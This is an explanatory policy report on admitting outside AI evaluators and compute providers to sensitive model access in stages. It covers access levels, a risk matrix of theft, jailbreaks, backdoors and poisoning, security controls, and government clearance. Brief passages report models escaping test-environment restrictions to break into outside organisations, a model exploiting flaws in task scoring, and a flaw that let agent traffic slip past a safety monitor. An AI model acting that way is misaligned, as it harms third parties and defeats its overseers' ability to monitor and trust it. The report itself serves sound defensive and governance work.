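# Staged certification of AI evaluators and compute providers before they receive sensitive access

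## Who asks for access, what they receive, and what can go wrong

Staged certification is a proposed procedure for giving outside organisations step-by-step access to frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. An organisation passes a set of checks, works under narrow limits for a trial period, and then gains, keeps or loses access depending on its record. Developers rely on outsiders to test and run their models, and either job can give people access to material whose theft or misuse would do serious harm. The clearest example is a model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that make it up, because anyone who copies them has the model. Other examples are versions with the safeguards switched off, training data, and internal findings about a model's weak points.

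Third-party evaluators are organisations, separate from the developer, that test a model or examine the developer's safety practices. METR, a nonprofit, is one. In October, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic explained that it cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as training details, is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the material to evaluators, who publish their conclusions.

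Evaluators need more than an ordinary customer's account, partly for technical reasons. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the safeguards on a commercial model hide the upper limit of what it can do. Query caps may leave an evaluator with too few samples for a sound result. Customers also see the model only after release, when any dangerous capability is already available to other users.

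Compute providers own or operate the data centres and chips on which a developer trains or serves its models. Microsoft's Azure cloud service, for example, hosts OpenAI's GPT-4o and, as Charnock and colleagues mention, lets customers fine-tune it, that is, train it further on their own examples. A model cannot run without its weights, so the host has them on its machines even if its staff never query the model. Its technicians need access to the racks, the network and the administrative keys, none of which a customer gets. Unlike an evaluator, which has to ask for access, a host has some from the moment the developer loads the model. The open question is how much its staff can do with that access.

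### Four decisions that sound alike

Certification, accreditation, authorisation and clearance are separate decisions by separate bodies, though writers on this subject use the terms loosely. Suppose a twelve-person company, Harrow, tests whether models can help someone make a dangerous pathogen.

Harrow first hires a certification firm, which inspects Harrow's laptops, locks and staff screening against a published security standard and issues a certificate. Certification is a finding that an organisation, person or system meets stated requirements. A developer who sees the certificate learns that Harrow met those requirements at the time of the inspection, but not whether Harrow is good at testing models.

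Accreditation covers that second matter. It is formal recognition that a body is competent to carry out a given kind of assessment. An accreditation body would examine Harrow's methods and the qualifications of its biologists. The certification firm may also be accredited to certify, which is one reason people confuse the two terms. For frontier AI, accreditation was still a proposal at the start of 2026. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommended an accreditation programme for auditors "with tiered certifications", along with an oversight body able to revoke accreditation.

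Next, Harrow asks a developer to let three named employees query an unreleased model for twenty working days, for biology tests only. The developer agrees. Authorisation is this decision by a system's owner to let a given party use it for a given purpose. Harrow's certificate and accreditation may help, but they do not oblige the developer to agree, and the developer can agree without seeing either. Brundage and colleagues describe access to non-public information as governed by custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

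Finally, a government department wants Harrow to compare the model's answers with a classified assessment of a weapons programme. The government investigates Harrow's lead biologist and grants her a security clearance, which means she is eligible for access to classified information. Harrow also needs a facility clearance to take on classified work as a company. Even then, she sees only what the task requires, under a rule officials call need-to-know. Her clearance does not give her access to the developer's model, which belongs to a private company. The developer can close Harrow's account in an afternoon, even if the clearance and the certificate remain valid for years.

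### What an evaluator can do at each level

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues tried to define it, drawing on published evaluation reports and the research literature. They described three levels of access, based on how much access to the model, information about it, and time a developer grants.

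AL1 is black-box access, in which the evaluator submits queries and reads the outputs. The evaluator still gets much more than a customer does. It works before release, sees the chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before answering), and can query a "helpful-only" variant that was never trained to refuse harmful requests. It can also turn off the classifiers, which are filters that screen questions and answers. The developer supplies the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) and a description of its safeguards, and gives the evaluator at least 20 business days. An evaluator with this access can find dangerous capabilities and obvious weaknesses. But queries cover only a small fraction of possible inputs, so the results depend heavily on the evaluator's skill at prompting, and black-box methods have a poor record at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours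 set off by a particular trigger.

AL2, or grey-box access, also lets the evaluator see part of the model's workings and fine-tune it without filters. The evaluator sees log-probabilities, which record how much probability the model gave each possible next fragment of text. It can use them to estimate how often the model would give a dangerous answer without asking the same question a thousand times. Fine-tuning on harmful examples can bring out abilities that prompting alone does not, which gives a better estimate of the worst case. However, a skilled evaluator can also use log-probabilities to work out parts of the model's size and architecture, which developers treat as trade secrets.

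At AL3, white-box access, the evaluator can read and alter the model's activations, the internal signals that pass through it as it works, and can train the model towards an objective of its own. It also gets full internal test reports, a detailed breakdown of the training data, and more than 20 business days. With this access, the evaluator can look inside the model for signs that it is deliberately underperforming on a test. This level of access is also the most useful to a dishonest evaluator, because activations and related data can help someone reconstruct parts of the weights. Charnock and colleagues think an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers would reduce that risk.

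Practice fell short of the scale when they wrote. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week, and they reported that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model. They considered AL2 "clearly within reach".

The employee-like access that METR now has does not fit neatly on this scale. AL1 to AL3 describe what an evaluator may do to a model and read about it, but they don't cover access to physical spaces or staff. In AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026), more than a hundred signatories asked developers to give embedded evaluators the same access as their own highly privileged employees, including access to physical spaces and one-to-one conversations with staff, with exceptions for customers' data.

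### Seven kinds of access, seven kinds of risk

A level describes how deep the access goes, but a security team also needs to know which part of the system it is opening. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) gives the fullest published scheme for this. The paper, from a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, lists seven access types and places each on the AL scale.

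| Access type | What it opens | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Query and inference | Answers, refusals, chain of thought, scores for possible outputs | AL1–AL3 |
| Model internals (read) | Weights, activations and architecture, to inspect | AL2–AL3 |
| Model internals (write) | Weights, activations and safety controls, to change; includes fine-tuning | AL2–AL3 |
| Configuration | System prompts and settings | AL1–AL3 |
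| Training and evaluation data | Datasets, test results, the developer's own threat models | AL1–AL3 |
| Environment and scaffolding | Code execution, network connections, login tokens, filters | AL1–AL3 |
| Compute and inference infrastructure | Servers, hardware, network, power and cooling details | AL2–AL3 |

Hurel and colleagues take the labels AL1 to AL3 from Charnock's paper, published four months earlier, but define them differently. They put the raw chain of thought and the system prompt at AL2, while Charnock's group puts both at AL1. An evaluator whose contract promises "AL1 access" would have to check which definition applies. The discrepancy is easy to fix, but the labels are meant to prevent this kind of confusion.

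The taskforce then sorts what can go wrong into seven categories. Model theft means that an adversary obtains a working copy, either by taking the weights or by distillation, which is training a new model on large numbers of the old one's answers. Capability reconstruction means that a rival learns enough about the training methods and data to build a similar model without a copy of the original. Model manipulation means altering the model, for instance by poisoning its training data or planting a backdoor. Safety bypass means getting round the model's safeguards without changing the model, either with a cunning prompt (a jailbreak) or with instructions hidden in a document that the model reads. Accidental exposure is an unintended leak, such as a weight file left in a badly configured storage folder. Credential compromise means that an intruder steals an evaluator's login and uses it. Access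 persistence means that someone keeps using an account that stays open after the authorised period.

Nobody has published a figure for how often any of this happens when a developer gives an evaluator access. The taskforce warns that some of its threats are hypothetical and that its examples need not come from evaluations. Most do not, including the former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with stealing trade secrets and the thieves who took login tokens from a sales chatbot. The closest case is Meta's LLaMA. Meta distributed the model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and all of it, including the weights, later appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues classify this as accidental exposure, although somebody with a copy had to upload it. Charnock and colleagues call leaks by evaluators unlikely but give no numbers.

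### How the risk matrix works

The taskforce's main product is a matrix that rates how much each type of access contributes to each risk. It has eight rows because it lists training data and evaluation data separately. It also adds a column for weaponisation, the use of a model's abilities to do real harm, which it treats as an outcome of the other risks. "High" means that the access type is a primary mechanism for the threat and the attack would be much harder without it. "Medium" means that the access helps meaningfully but isn't the main route, and "low" means that it contributes little or indirectly.

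| Risk | Query access | Write access to model internals |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium: distillation through systematic queries | Medium: copying out weights with the safety training removed |
| Capability reconstruction | Low: mapping abilities by probing | Not applicable |
| Model manipulation | Not applicable | High: poisoning, backdoors, removal of safety controls |
| Safety bypass | High: exploiting patterns in what the model refuses | High: fine-tuning the safety training away |
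| Weaponisation | Medium: spreading jailbreaks that work | High: setting off a planted backdoor |
| Accidental exposure | Low: unintended disclosure of weaknesses | Medium: experiments with unforeseen effects |
| Credential compromise | Medium: leaked or shared logins | Medium: a route to higher privileges |
| Access persistence | Medium: querying beyond the approved scope | High: continued unauthorised changes |

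Hurel and colleagues conclude that write access carries the highest risk of any type, and that query access and evaluation data carry the lowest overall. That seems right, but safety bypass is rated "high" for both query and write access, even though a jailbreak lasts only for the session, while removing safety training from the weights affects every later user of that model. The ratings match because they measure how much an access type contributes to an attack, not how likely the attack is or how much damage it would do. A developer therefore cannot add up a row to get a quantity of risk.

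The write row is also coarse. It gives the same ratings to fine-tuning through an interface, which Azure's customers can already do with GPT-4o, and to direct editing of the weights, which no customer can do. Anyone deciding on a real request would want to rate the two separately.

The ratings are based on expert judgement, informed by academic research and public incident reports. The taskforce held three online workshops between October and December 2025, and 39 experts contributed in all, including evaluators, security specialists and people from frontier developers. The authors call the ratings "merely indicative rather than conclusive" and want to replace them over time with data from real evaluations. Google supported the project, though the authors state that their views are not necessarily Google's. Google has a stake in how people rate these risks because it also decides which evaluators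 can access its own models. The matrix is much more useful as a checklist of what to ask about a given request (the authors attach security controls to each risk) than as a measurement.

### No shared standard so far

Hurel and colleagues found in May 2026 that no shared international standard existed for giving third parties access to frontier models. They called access decisions "ad hoc" and security expectations inconsistent. No one appears to have published such a standard by mid-October 2026, though several documents cover related subjects.

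The closest in form is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), produced in July by government bodies from ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It covers how third-party evaluators should choose, run and debug automated tests, but not who may run them on an unreleased model or what checks should come first. OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) as a contribution to emerging standards. Its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what an assessment should disclose, such as the system tested and the methods used to draw out its abilities. These disclosures would make results easier to compare but would not determine which evaluators should get access.

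At the end of September, executives of six AI companies signed a White House document pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported on the pledge and described evaluators as still working without a uniform set of rules.

Evaluators have one standard of their own, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations and predates the taskforce's report. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum letter cite early adoption of AEF-1 and add that "far more work will be necessary". The letter's five conditions cover independence, a range of evaluators, openness about findings, protection from retaliation, and access. Four of them are mostly about what developers owe evaluators, and none sets out the security checks an evaluator should pass before a developer gives it access.

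## How staged admission works, from the list of roles to the end of access

The parts of a staged admission procedure already exist, but in separate documents. Hurel and colleagues list security controls for seven of the eight risks in their matrix, with no separate entry for model manipulation. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, sets out a principle of "security readiness", which requires outside assessors to show that they can handle privileged access before they get any. NIST, the US standards institute, provides the most detailed rules on accounts and outside staff in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, its catalogue of controls for computer systems.

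None of these arranges the parts in sequence for an AI evaluator. Hurel and colleagues come closest with "tiered access", but their tiers depend on an evaluator's clearance or the scope of its work. Staged certification also lets evaluators advance by building a good record.

The parts combine into eight steps. The table assumes that the developer makes the decisions because it owns the system, but an outside body could make some of them instead.

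| Step | Purpose | Evidence it produces | Who decides | What failure leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List the roles | Find out what the work requires | A role inventory | Developer's evaluation lead, from the evaluator's proposal | No accounts until the evaluator can justify each role |
| 2. Assign access and risk | Give each role the least access that does the job | Permissions, risk rating and expiry date for each role | Developer's security team | A narrower role, or none |
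| 3. Check the organisation and its people | Keep out parties that cannot protect the material or have a motive to misuse it | Security assessment, ownership and conflict declarations, screening results | Developer's security and legal teams | Repairs and a new application, exclusion of one person, or refusal |
| 4. Run a trial | See how the evaluator works when little is at stake | Logs, incident reports, a finished piece of testing | Security team, with power to suspend at once | Suspension |
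| 5. Review | Compare the record with written criteria | A decision with reasons | A panel with members from outside the model's own team | Repeat, demotion or removal |
| 6. Widen access | Open what the next task requires | New permissions with a new expiry date | The system's owner | Access stays as it was |
| 7. Re-check | Catch changes since admission | Fresh declarations, a list of live accounts | Security team | Narrower access or suspension |
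| 8. Revoke | End access on time, or early | Closed accounts, proof of deletion | Automatic at expiry, otherwise the security team | A security incident, if any account is still live |

### The role inventory

The evaluator starts the inventory by describing each job in the evaluation, rather than the people who will do it, and the developer works out the least access each job requires. NIST's rule on account management, which G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53* reprints, supplies most of the inventory's fields. The rule requires an organisation to define which types of account it allows and which it forbids, appoint managers for them, set conditions for holding a role, list the authorised users and their privileges, and say who approves each new account. US agencies similarly designate how sensitive a post is before they investigate the person who will fill it.

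FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving cloud services. Under its *External Personnel Security*, cloud providers must document any nationality requirement for each type of account, or state explicitly that there is none. An evaluator with staff from several countries would want to know about any such requirement before proposing names.

The inventory below is an example for an evaluation that starts on 11 January 2027. Its roles, checks and dates are invented, but each risk rating is the one Hurel and colleagues give to the matching type of access.

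| Role (illustration) | Access | A main risk and its rating | Checks | Expires in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test designer | Queries the model with safeguards on (AL1) | Safety bypass: high | Identity, conflicts of interest | 5 February |
| Operator of tests with safeguards off | Queries a helpful-only version with the filters off (AL1) | Weaponisation: medium | As above, plus references, work history and a clean trial | 5 March |
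| Fine-tuning engineer | Sees log-probabilities and trains copies in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment (AL2) | Model manipulation: high | As for the operator, plus approval of each training job | 2 April |
| Interpretability researcher | Reads activations on the developer's servers, with no export (AL3) | Model theft: high | As for the operator, plus a 12-month bar on joining a rival developer | 30 April |
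| System administrator | Opens and closes the evaluator's accounts and keeps its logs, but cannot query the model | Access persistence: high | Background check, no testing role | 14 May |
| Report editor | Reads test results and draft findings, but has no model access | Accidental exposure: high | Identity, training in handling dangerous findings | 28 May |

Hurel and colleagues rate evaluation data "high" for accidental exposure because a leak would reveal sensitive findings and methods. The report editor handles this data without using the model, so a list of everyone with a model login would leave the editor out. The operator who works with safeguards off is rated only "medium" because the matrix has one row for all queries, whether or not the safeguards are on. Most developers would probably consider that operator a bigger risk than the test designer, so they would have to correct the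 rating by hand.

The administrator has no testing role because nobody should keep the logs of their own work. NIST's entry on separation of duties covers such cases. A ten-person company will struggle to follow it, but the inventory at least shows where one person holds two roles that should be separate.

### Checking the organisation and its people

The Frontier Model Forum expects assessors to follow strict data-handling protocols, keep confidentiality agreements and have robust access controls. Hurel and colleagues want a mandatory assessment of an evaluator's "security posture" before it gets access. Neither defines a pass mark, so a developer has to set its own. For example, it might require an encrypted disk on every laptop and a hardware key for every login.

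Ownership gets less attention. Hurel and colleagues name states and competitors as the main actors who would steal a model, but their controls include only a general entry for "third-party vetting" and don't specifically address who owns or funds the evaluator. A developer would want to know whether any of the evaluator's investors or clients has a stake in a rival. It should also check whether the evaluator depends on it for most of its income, which would give the evaluator a reason to be lenient.

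For individuals, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests vetting and a cooling-off period during which an evaluator may not join one of the developer's competitors. It cites US bank supervision, where certain senior examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. The precedent is imperfect because the banking rule stops examiners from moving to the institution they examined, whereas the AI proposal stops evaluators from taking the developer's secrets to a rival. Still, the paper makes a fair point that an evaluator under such a restriction could pose less of this risk than the developer's own employees, who may be free to leave for a competitor.

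Hurel and colleagues group their controls by risk and by kind (technical, procedural or contractual). Most of the controls fit the steps of staged admission if sorted by when they apply.

| | Technical | Procedural | Contractual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before access | Interfaces limited to the task, multifactor login, hardware keys | Vetting and screening, security training, need-to-know approval | Security-posture assessment, intellectual property clauses, legal protection for good-faith research |
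| During access | Secure enclaves (isolated hardware areas) for weights, environments that block export, sandboxed fine-tuning, watermarked outputs | Session logs and their review, review of query patterns, monitoring for anomalies, a protocol for unexpected discoveries | Notice of breaches, disclosure of dangerous capabilities to the developer within a set number of hours, a ban on logging outputs for distillation |
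| At the end | Credentials that expire automatically | Termination checklists, offboarding | Data destruction, fixed end dates, a search for dormant accounts |

Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for all the technical controls and both sides jointly responsible for nearly all the procedural and contractual ones. They give none to the evaluator alone. Joint responsibility is weak for a task like reviewing session logs, since each side can assume the other is doing it. The contract should make one side responsible for each task.

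The list also has a gap, because Hurel and colleagues focused on risks that people cause or amplify and set aside cases in which the model itself misbehaves. In July 2026, two months after the list was published, OpenAI's models got round restrictions on internet access during an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had reached the internet through misconfigured test environments and broken into three organisations, as Charnock and colleagues recount. An honest and well-screened evaluator could make the same mistake. The security assessment therefore has to cover the environment in which the evaluator will run the model, as well as the evaluator's staff and laptops.

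### The trial and the review

A trial gives the evaluator real work in which a mistake would do little harm. A good choice is to re-run one of the developer's own evaluations by the original procedure, which the Frontier Model Forum calls replication testing. This often exposes errors in the original code, or a result that depends on small changes in wording. The developer can compare the evaluator's result with its own, so the trial gives evidence of the evaluator's skill as well as its conduct. The trial can also use a model that is already on the market.

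NIST lists "probationary periods" under system monitoring, which fits a trial because the developer watches a newcomer more closely as well as giving it less access. A trial without incidents is better evidence that the newcomer is careful than that it isn't waiting until the trial ends to steal something.

The developer should write the review criteria before the trial begins, because otherwise it can find a reason to fail any evaluator whose findings it dislikes. Some criteria concern conduct: how many rules the evaluator broke, how quickly it reported each breach, and whether it returned or destroyed the data. Others concern the quality of the work, and for those a developer could borrow OpenAI's list of what an evaluation report should contain. The list includes the claim being tested, the content of the tasks, the exact system and its settings, the budget, the methods for drawing out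 the model's abilities, and the checks for misleading results.

OpenAI describes a case that shows why a review should include those last checks. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at a given reliability. When METR's reviewers read the runs, they found that the model had achieved some successes by exploiting flaws in the tasks or the scoring. Discounting those successes reduced the estimate to about 6 hours. An evaluator that stopped at the first estimate should fail the review on quality, even if it had followed every security rule.

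### What can widen, and why not all at once

A developer can vary at least six things: the depth of access, its duration, the number of people, the closeness of supervision, the network connection, and whether the safeguards are on. These don't have to increase together.

The embedded assessments of 2026, in which outsiders worked inside a developer, were deep but small. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify agents' traffic, so monitoring was much less likely to cover it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. In the summer, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on site at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could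 ask for more transcripts but could not query the model involved.

One reason to vary these things separately is that tasks differ. A researcher who studies activations may need deep access to the model but no internet connection, while someone who tests a web-browsing agent may need the reverse. Another reason is that some permissions are much more dangerous in combination. Customers already use models with internet access and working safeguards, and a model without safeguards can do only limited harm in a sealed environment, but a model with internet access and no safeguards could attack real targets. When a developer turns the safeguards off, it therefore makes sense to also cut the network connection and reduce the number of operators.

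OpenAI has widened access selectively in roughly this way, giving evaluators the model's chain of thought where they need it to look for deception or deliberate underperformance. METR and Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly pursue their own goals, have used this access since GPT-5.

Tight limits make results less accurate. OpenAI cites a cyber evaluation in which the UK's AI Security Institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text a model processes. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. An evaluator with a small trial quota would therefore report a lower score for the same model. The evaluator should describe that score as a lower bound, and the developer should not cite it as evidence that the model is safe.

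Proposals also differ on how much access evaluators should get by default. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive only the minimum information necessary. Charnock and colleagues would give embedded evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work, plus anything else they request unless the developer gives a specific reason for refusing. Staged admission can use the first rule during the trial, when the evaluator would have to justify each request, and the second after a good review, when the developer would have to justify each refusal.

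### Re-checks and the end of access

NIST ties re-checks to events. Its account rules, which Open Security Architecture's *AC-02 Account Management* summarises, require someone to tell the account manager when an account is no longer required, when a user leaves or changes jobs, and when a user's need-to-know changes. For outside staff, NIST's text, which FedRAMP republishes, requires the supplier to report within a set time when anyone with credentials or system privileges transfers or leaves. An AI developer would also want to re-check when an evaluator's ownership or funding changes and when a much more capable model arrives.

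NIST requires an organisation to disable an account that has expired, no longer belongs to anyone, violates policy, or has been inactive for a set time, according to CSF Tools' *AC-2(3): Disable Accounts*. Each organisation sets its own time limits. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, for example, disables such accounts within 24 hours and sets the inactivity limit at 180 days, according to TAMU-CC's *AC-2(3) Account Management*. An AI developer could reasonably copy the 24-hour limit for routine cases, but 180 days would be far too long, because an evaluator's unused login could stay open for about six months after a four-week project.

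An expiry date solves most of that problem. Under NIST's guidance on temporary accounts, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Automated Temporary and Emergency Account Management*, accounts end automatically after a set period "rather than at the convenience of the system administrator". A forgotten account therefore closes unless somebody renews it.

Removing a person early is harder. NIST tells organisations to disable the accounts of high-risk individuals within a set time of discovering the risk. STIG Viewer's *Disable Accounts for High-risk Individuals* defines these as people for whom there is reliable evidence that they intend to use their access to cause harm, or that an adversary will cause harm through them. System administrators, lawyers, personnel managers and authorising officials have to coordinate closely. Organisations sometimes disable a person's account before telling them they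 are dismissed, according to Open Security Architecture's entry on terminations. Removing an evaluator is more complicated because the suspect works for another company, and the developer has to decide when to inform that employer. The developer should usually suspend the account before investigating, since a wrongly suspended operator loses only a few days' work.

Revoking access cannot undo what a person has already learned or copied. Data-destruction clauses and cooling-off periods address this only as far as anyone can enforce them.

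### A worked example

Marlow is a hypothetical evaluator with ten staff that tests whether models can find and exploit software flaws. It does not yet have AL1 access to any model, and it wants AL2 access to a developer's next model. Both published versions of the scale include log-probabilities and fine-tuning in AL2. The developer plans three stages. All the numbers in this example are assumptions.

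The developer treats a breach as serious if sensitive material leaves the approved environment, somebody shares a login, or Marlow fails to report the breach within 24 hours. Any other broken rule is a minor breach.

| | Stage 1: trial | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | AL1, safeguards on, a model already on sale | AL1, safeguards off, the same model | AL2, safeguards off, the unreleased model |
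| Task | Repeat 40 of the developer's tests | Run 60 new tests | Fine-tune two copies and run all 100 tests |
| Entry criteria | No critical security fault and at most 3 lesser ones; conflict declarations from all 10 staff | No serious breach and at most 2 minor ones; at least 36 of 40 results reproduced | No serious breach and at most 1 minor one; complete records for all 60 tests |
| People with a login | 4 | 2 | 3 |
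| Working days | 20 | 15 | 30 |
| Query limit | 20,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Internet access for the model | 5 approved sites | None | None |
| Share of sessions the developer reviews | 10% | 100% | 30%, plus both training jobs |
| Triggers for immediate suspension | 1 serious breach or 3 minor ones | 1 serious breach or 2 minor ones | 1 serious breach, 2 minor ones or 1 unapproved training job |

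When Marlow is promoted from Stage 1 to Stage 2, it gets access to a model without safeguards. The developer tightens every other limit to compensate, so Marlow gets fewer logins and queries and loses internet access. At Stage 3, Marlow gets even deeper access, but the developer reviews fewer sessions because Marlow has a longer record by then.

In Stage 1, Marlow reproduces 37 of the 40 results and traces the other three to an error in the developer's scoring. It also reports one minor breach, in which an operator logged in from an unregistered laptop. Marlow passes after a review that takes five working days.

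The Stage 2 sandbox has no internet connection, but operators can download transcripts for the report once they have removed the dangerous details. On day 11, one operator downloads 14 unedited transcripts, some with working attack code, and puts them on Marlow's shared drive for the report editor. Nobody reports it. The developer finds the downloads in the logs during the review and disables the operator's account within the hour. It fails Marlow regardless of the quality of the 60 tests, because a serious breach is sufficient grounds for failure.

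The developer demotes Marlow to Stage 1 limits for ten working days. In that time Marlow deletes the files, finds out who opened them, and moves the editor's work into the developer's environment. The developer was also at fault, because it had promised to review every session but did so only after the stage was over, which left the transcripts on the drive for days. It now reads the logs on the same day and approves each download. Marlow then repeats Stage 2 with a different operator and passes. The first operator may reapply after six months, and a second serious breach within a year would end Marlow's admission.

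The failure adds 30 working days (ten for repairs, 15 for the repeat and five for another review), so Stage 3 starts on working day 76 instead of day 46. Even without the failure, Marlow would have waited nine weeks for AL2 access, longer than the one week that Claude Sonnet 4.5's outside evaluators had. If the developer began Stage 1 only when its new model was ready, it might well release the model before Marlow reached Stage 3. The first two stages therefore use a model already on sale, so that Marlow can complete them between evaluations and the developer has to authorise only the final stage when the new model arrives.

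## The case for government clearance, and how it differs from staged certification

The case for government clearance begins with people who do their jobs well as cover for spying, because a trial can't expose them. Suppose one of Marlow's operators works for a foreign intelligence service. Her references check out, she breaks no rules in the first two stages, and in Stage 3 she copies the material she came for.

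A state that wants to steal a model can place someone in a small evaluation firm and wait. A private screening company can call former employers, confirm degrees and search court records, but it can't learn that an applicant's old flatmate is an intelligence officer, or that an allied service has seen the applicant meet one. A government may know such things but often can't tell a company without exposing how it found out. If the government decides who gets access, it can act on what it knows without disclosing it.

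Some tests also depend on classified knowledge. Grading a model's answer about the design of a weapon requires knowing the right answer. A tester who works from published papers can check whether the model knows what is in them, but can't tell whether a further claim is a real design secret or nonsense. According to *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in its first year, working out how a model might lead to harm when planning a test often takes highly sensitive information about methods of attack and the people who might use them. AISI sees the ability to build such information into tests as the particular contribution of state evaluators.

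The argument for clearance based on classified knowledge is harder to answer than the one based on spies. An uncleared evaluator cannot lawfully see a classified answer key, however good its record. Clearance and private screening differ only in degree as protection against spies, because private screening can improve and cleared people have leaked secrets too.

### Public auditors for the most dangerous tests

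Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, develop the argument into a general rule about who should test what. They compared nine existing inspection regimes, all but one of them American, in areas including aircraft, medical software, company accounts, radio devices and the computer security of nuclear plants. For each, they recorded who writes the tests, gathers the evidence and judges it. They also rated "criticality", which combines how uncertain the risks are, how badly outsiders could be hurt, how costly it is to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is.

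Public bodies did more of the auditing in more critical industries. In aviation, they are heavily involved at every step. For radio devices, private auditors gather and judge the evidence, and the government only checks the auditors.

For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that a public body take a direct part in tests that concern critical risks, need grey- or white-box access and involve sensitive information. The testing team could include officials, government-appointed outside experts and senior people from the developer. Private firms under public oversight could handle audits of a developer's governance, most audits of its security and simple black-box benchmarks. As one possible safeguard, policymakers could require clearances for grey- and white-box audits of highly capable models.

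The clearance rule would cover AL2 and AL3 on the AL scale. It would leave out an operator who queries a model with its safeguards off, because that is still black-box access. Such an operator may see more dangerous material than a researcher reading activations, so a clearance rule based only on depth of access would miss one of the roles that most needs checking.

The recommendation is also stronger than the evidence for it. The authors acknowledge that the nine cases describe who carries out inspections, not whether the inspections work. AI's position on their scale is also uncertain. When all their factors are averaged, with 1 as low and 3 as high, company accounting scores 1.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66. Advanced AI scores between 1.7 and 2.86, so it could belong near financial ratings or above nuclear plants. One reason for the low end was that few laws restricted the sharing of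 information about AI models in 2024.

That has begun to change. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a classified assessment of AI models' cyberattack capabilities. National security agencies build the tests and decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Participating developers are asked to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before selected "trusted partners" get them. In August, Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) reported that the White House had completed the framework. The US government has therefore accepted the argument from classified knowledge, at least for cyber capabilities.

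Stein and colleagues do not treat clearance as a replacement for staged access. They recommend that developers "share access in stages" to build up a set of trusted auditors.

### How the United States clears a person

The lead biologist at Harrow, the hypothetical biology evaluator, can't apply for a clearance herself. A government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor her, because Executive Order 12968, the basis of the US system since 1995, ties eligibility to a demonstrated need for access.

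The level of the check depends on the job. For its own employees, an agency first assesses how much damage the holder of a post could do to national security. Under federal rules, a post is noncritical-sensitive if the damage could be significant or serious, critical-sensitive if it could be exceptionally grave, and special-sensitive if it could be inestimable. For a contractor like Harrow, the contract specifies the level of classified information the work involves. Most agencies use Confidential, Secret and Top Secret clearances. The Energy Department has its own, L and Q, which also cover secret information about nuclear weapons.

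**Questionnaire and investigation.** The biologist fills in a long form, traditionally Standard Form 86, about where she has lived and worked, her relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, drug use and any criminal record. Many questions cover the past seven or ten years. Investigators then check her answers against police, credit and other records. For a Top Secret clearance, they also interview her and people who know her. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts most of these investigations.

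If the form and the first record checks raise no concern, the government can grant her interim eligibility while the investigation continues. She could begin some of the classified work months before the final decision. The government can withdraw interim eligibility at any time, and she has no right to appeal.

An adjudicator who did not conduct the investigation compares the file with the 13 guidelines in Security Executive Agent Directive 4, which apply across the government. Four concern divided loyalties: allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference and outside activities. Seven concern judgement and vulnerability to pressure: sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions and criminal conduct. The other two cover how the applicant has handled protected information and used computer systems. A single problem need not be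 decisive, because the adjudicator considers how serious it was, how long ago it happened and what the applicant has done about it. An old debt that the applicant is paying off may not matter much, but hiding it on the form could lead to a denial. Under the directive, the adjudicator must resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security.

Before the biologist sees any files, she also has to sign a nondisclosure agreement, and whoever holds the information has to confirm her need-to-know.

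Agencies used to reinvestigate people with Top Secret clearances about every five years and those with Secret clearances every ten. They are replacing those reviews with continuous vetting, which uses automated checks to alert them to events such as an arrest or a sudden financial problem. Clearance holders also have to report certain foreign travel and contacts.

If the government refuses someone a clearance, it normally has to explain its reasons as fully as national security allows and let the applicant reply. An employee of a defence contractor can also ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. Applicants can't argue in court that they deserved the clearance, because the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to one.

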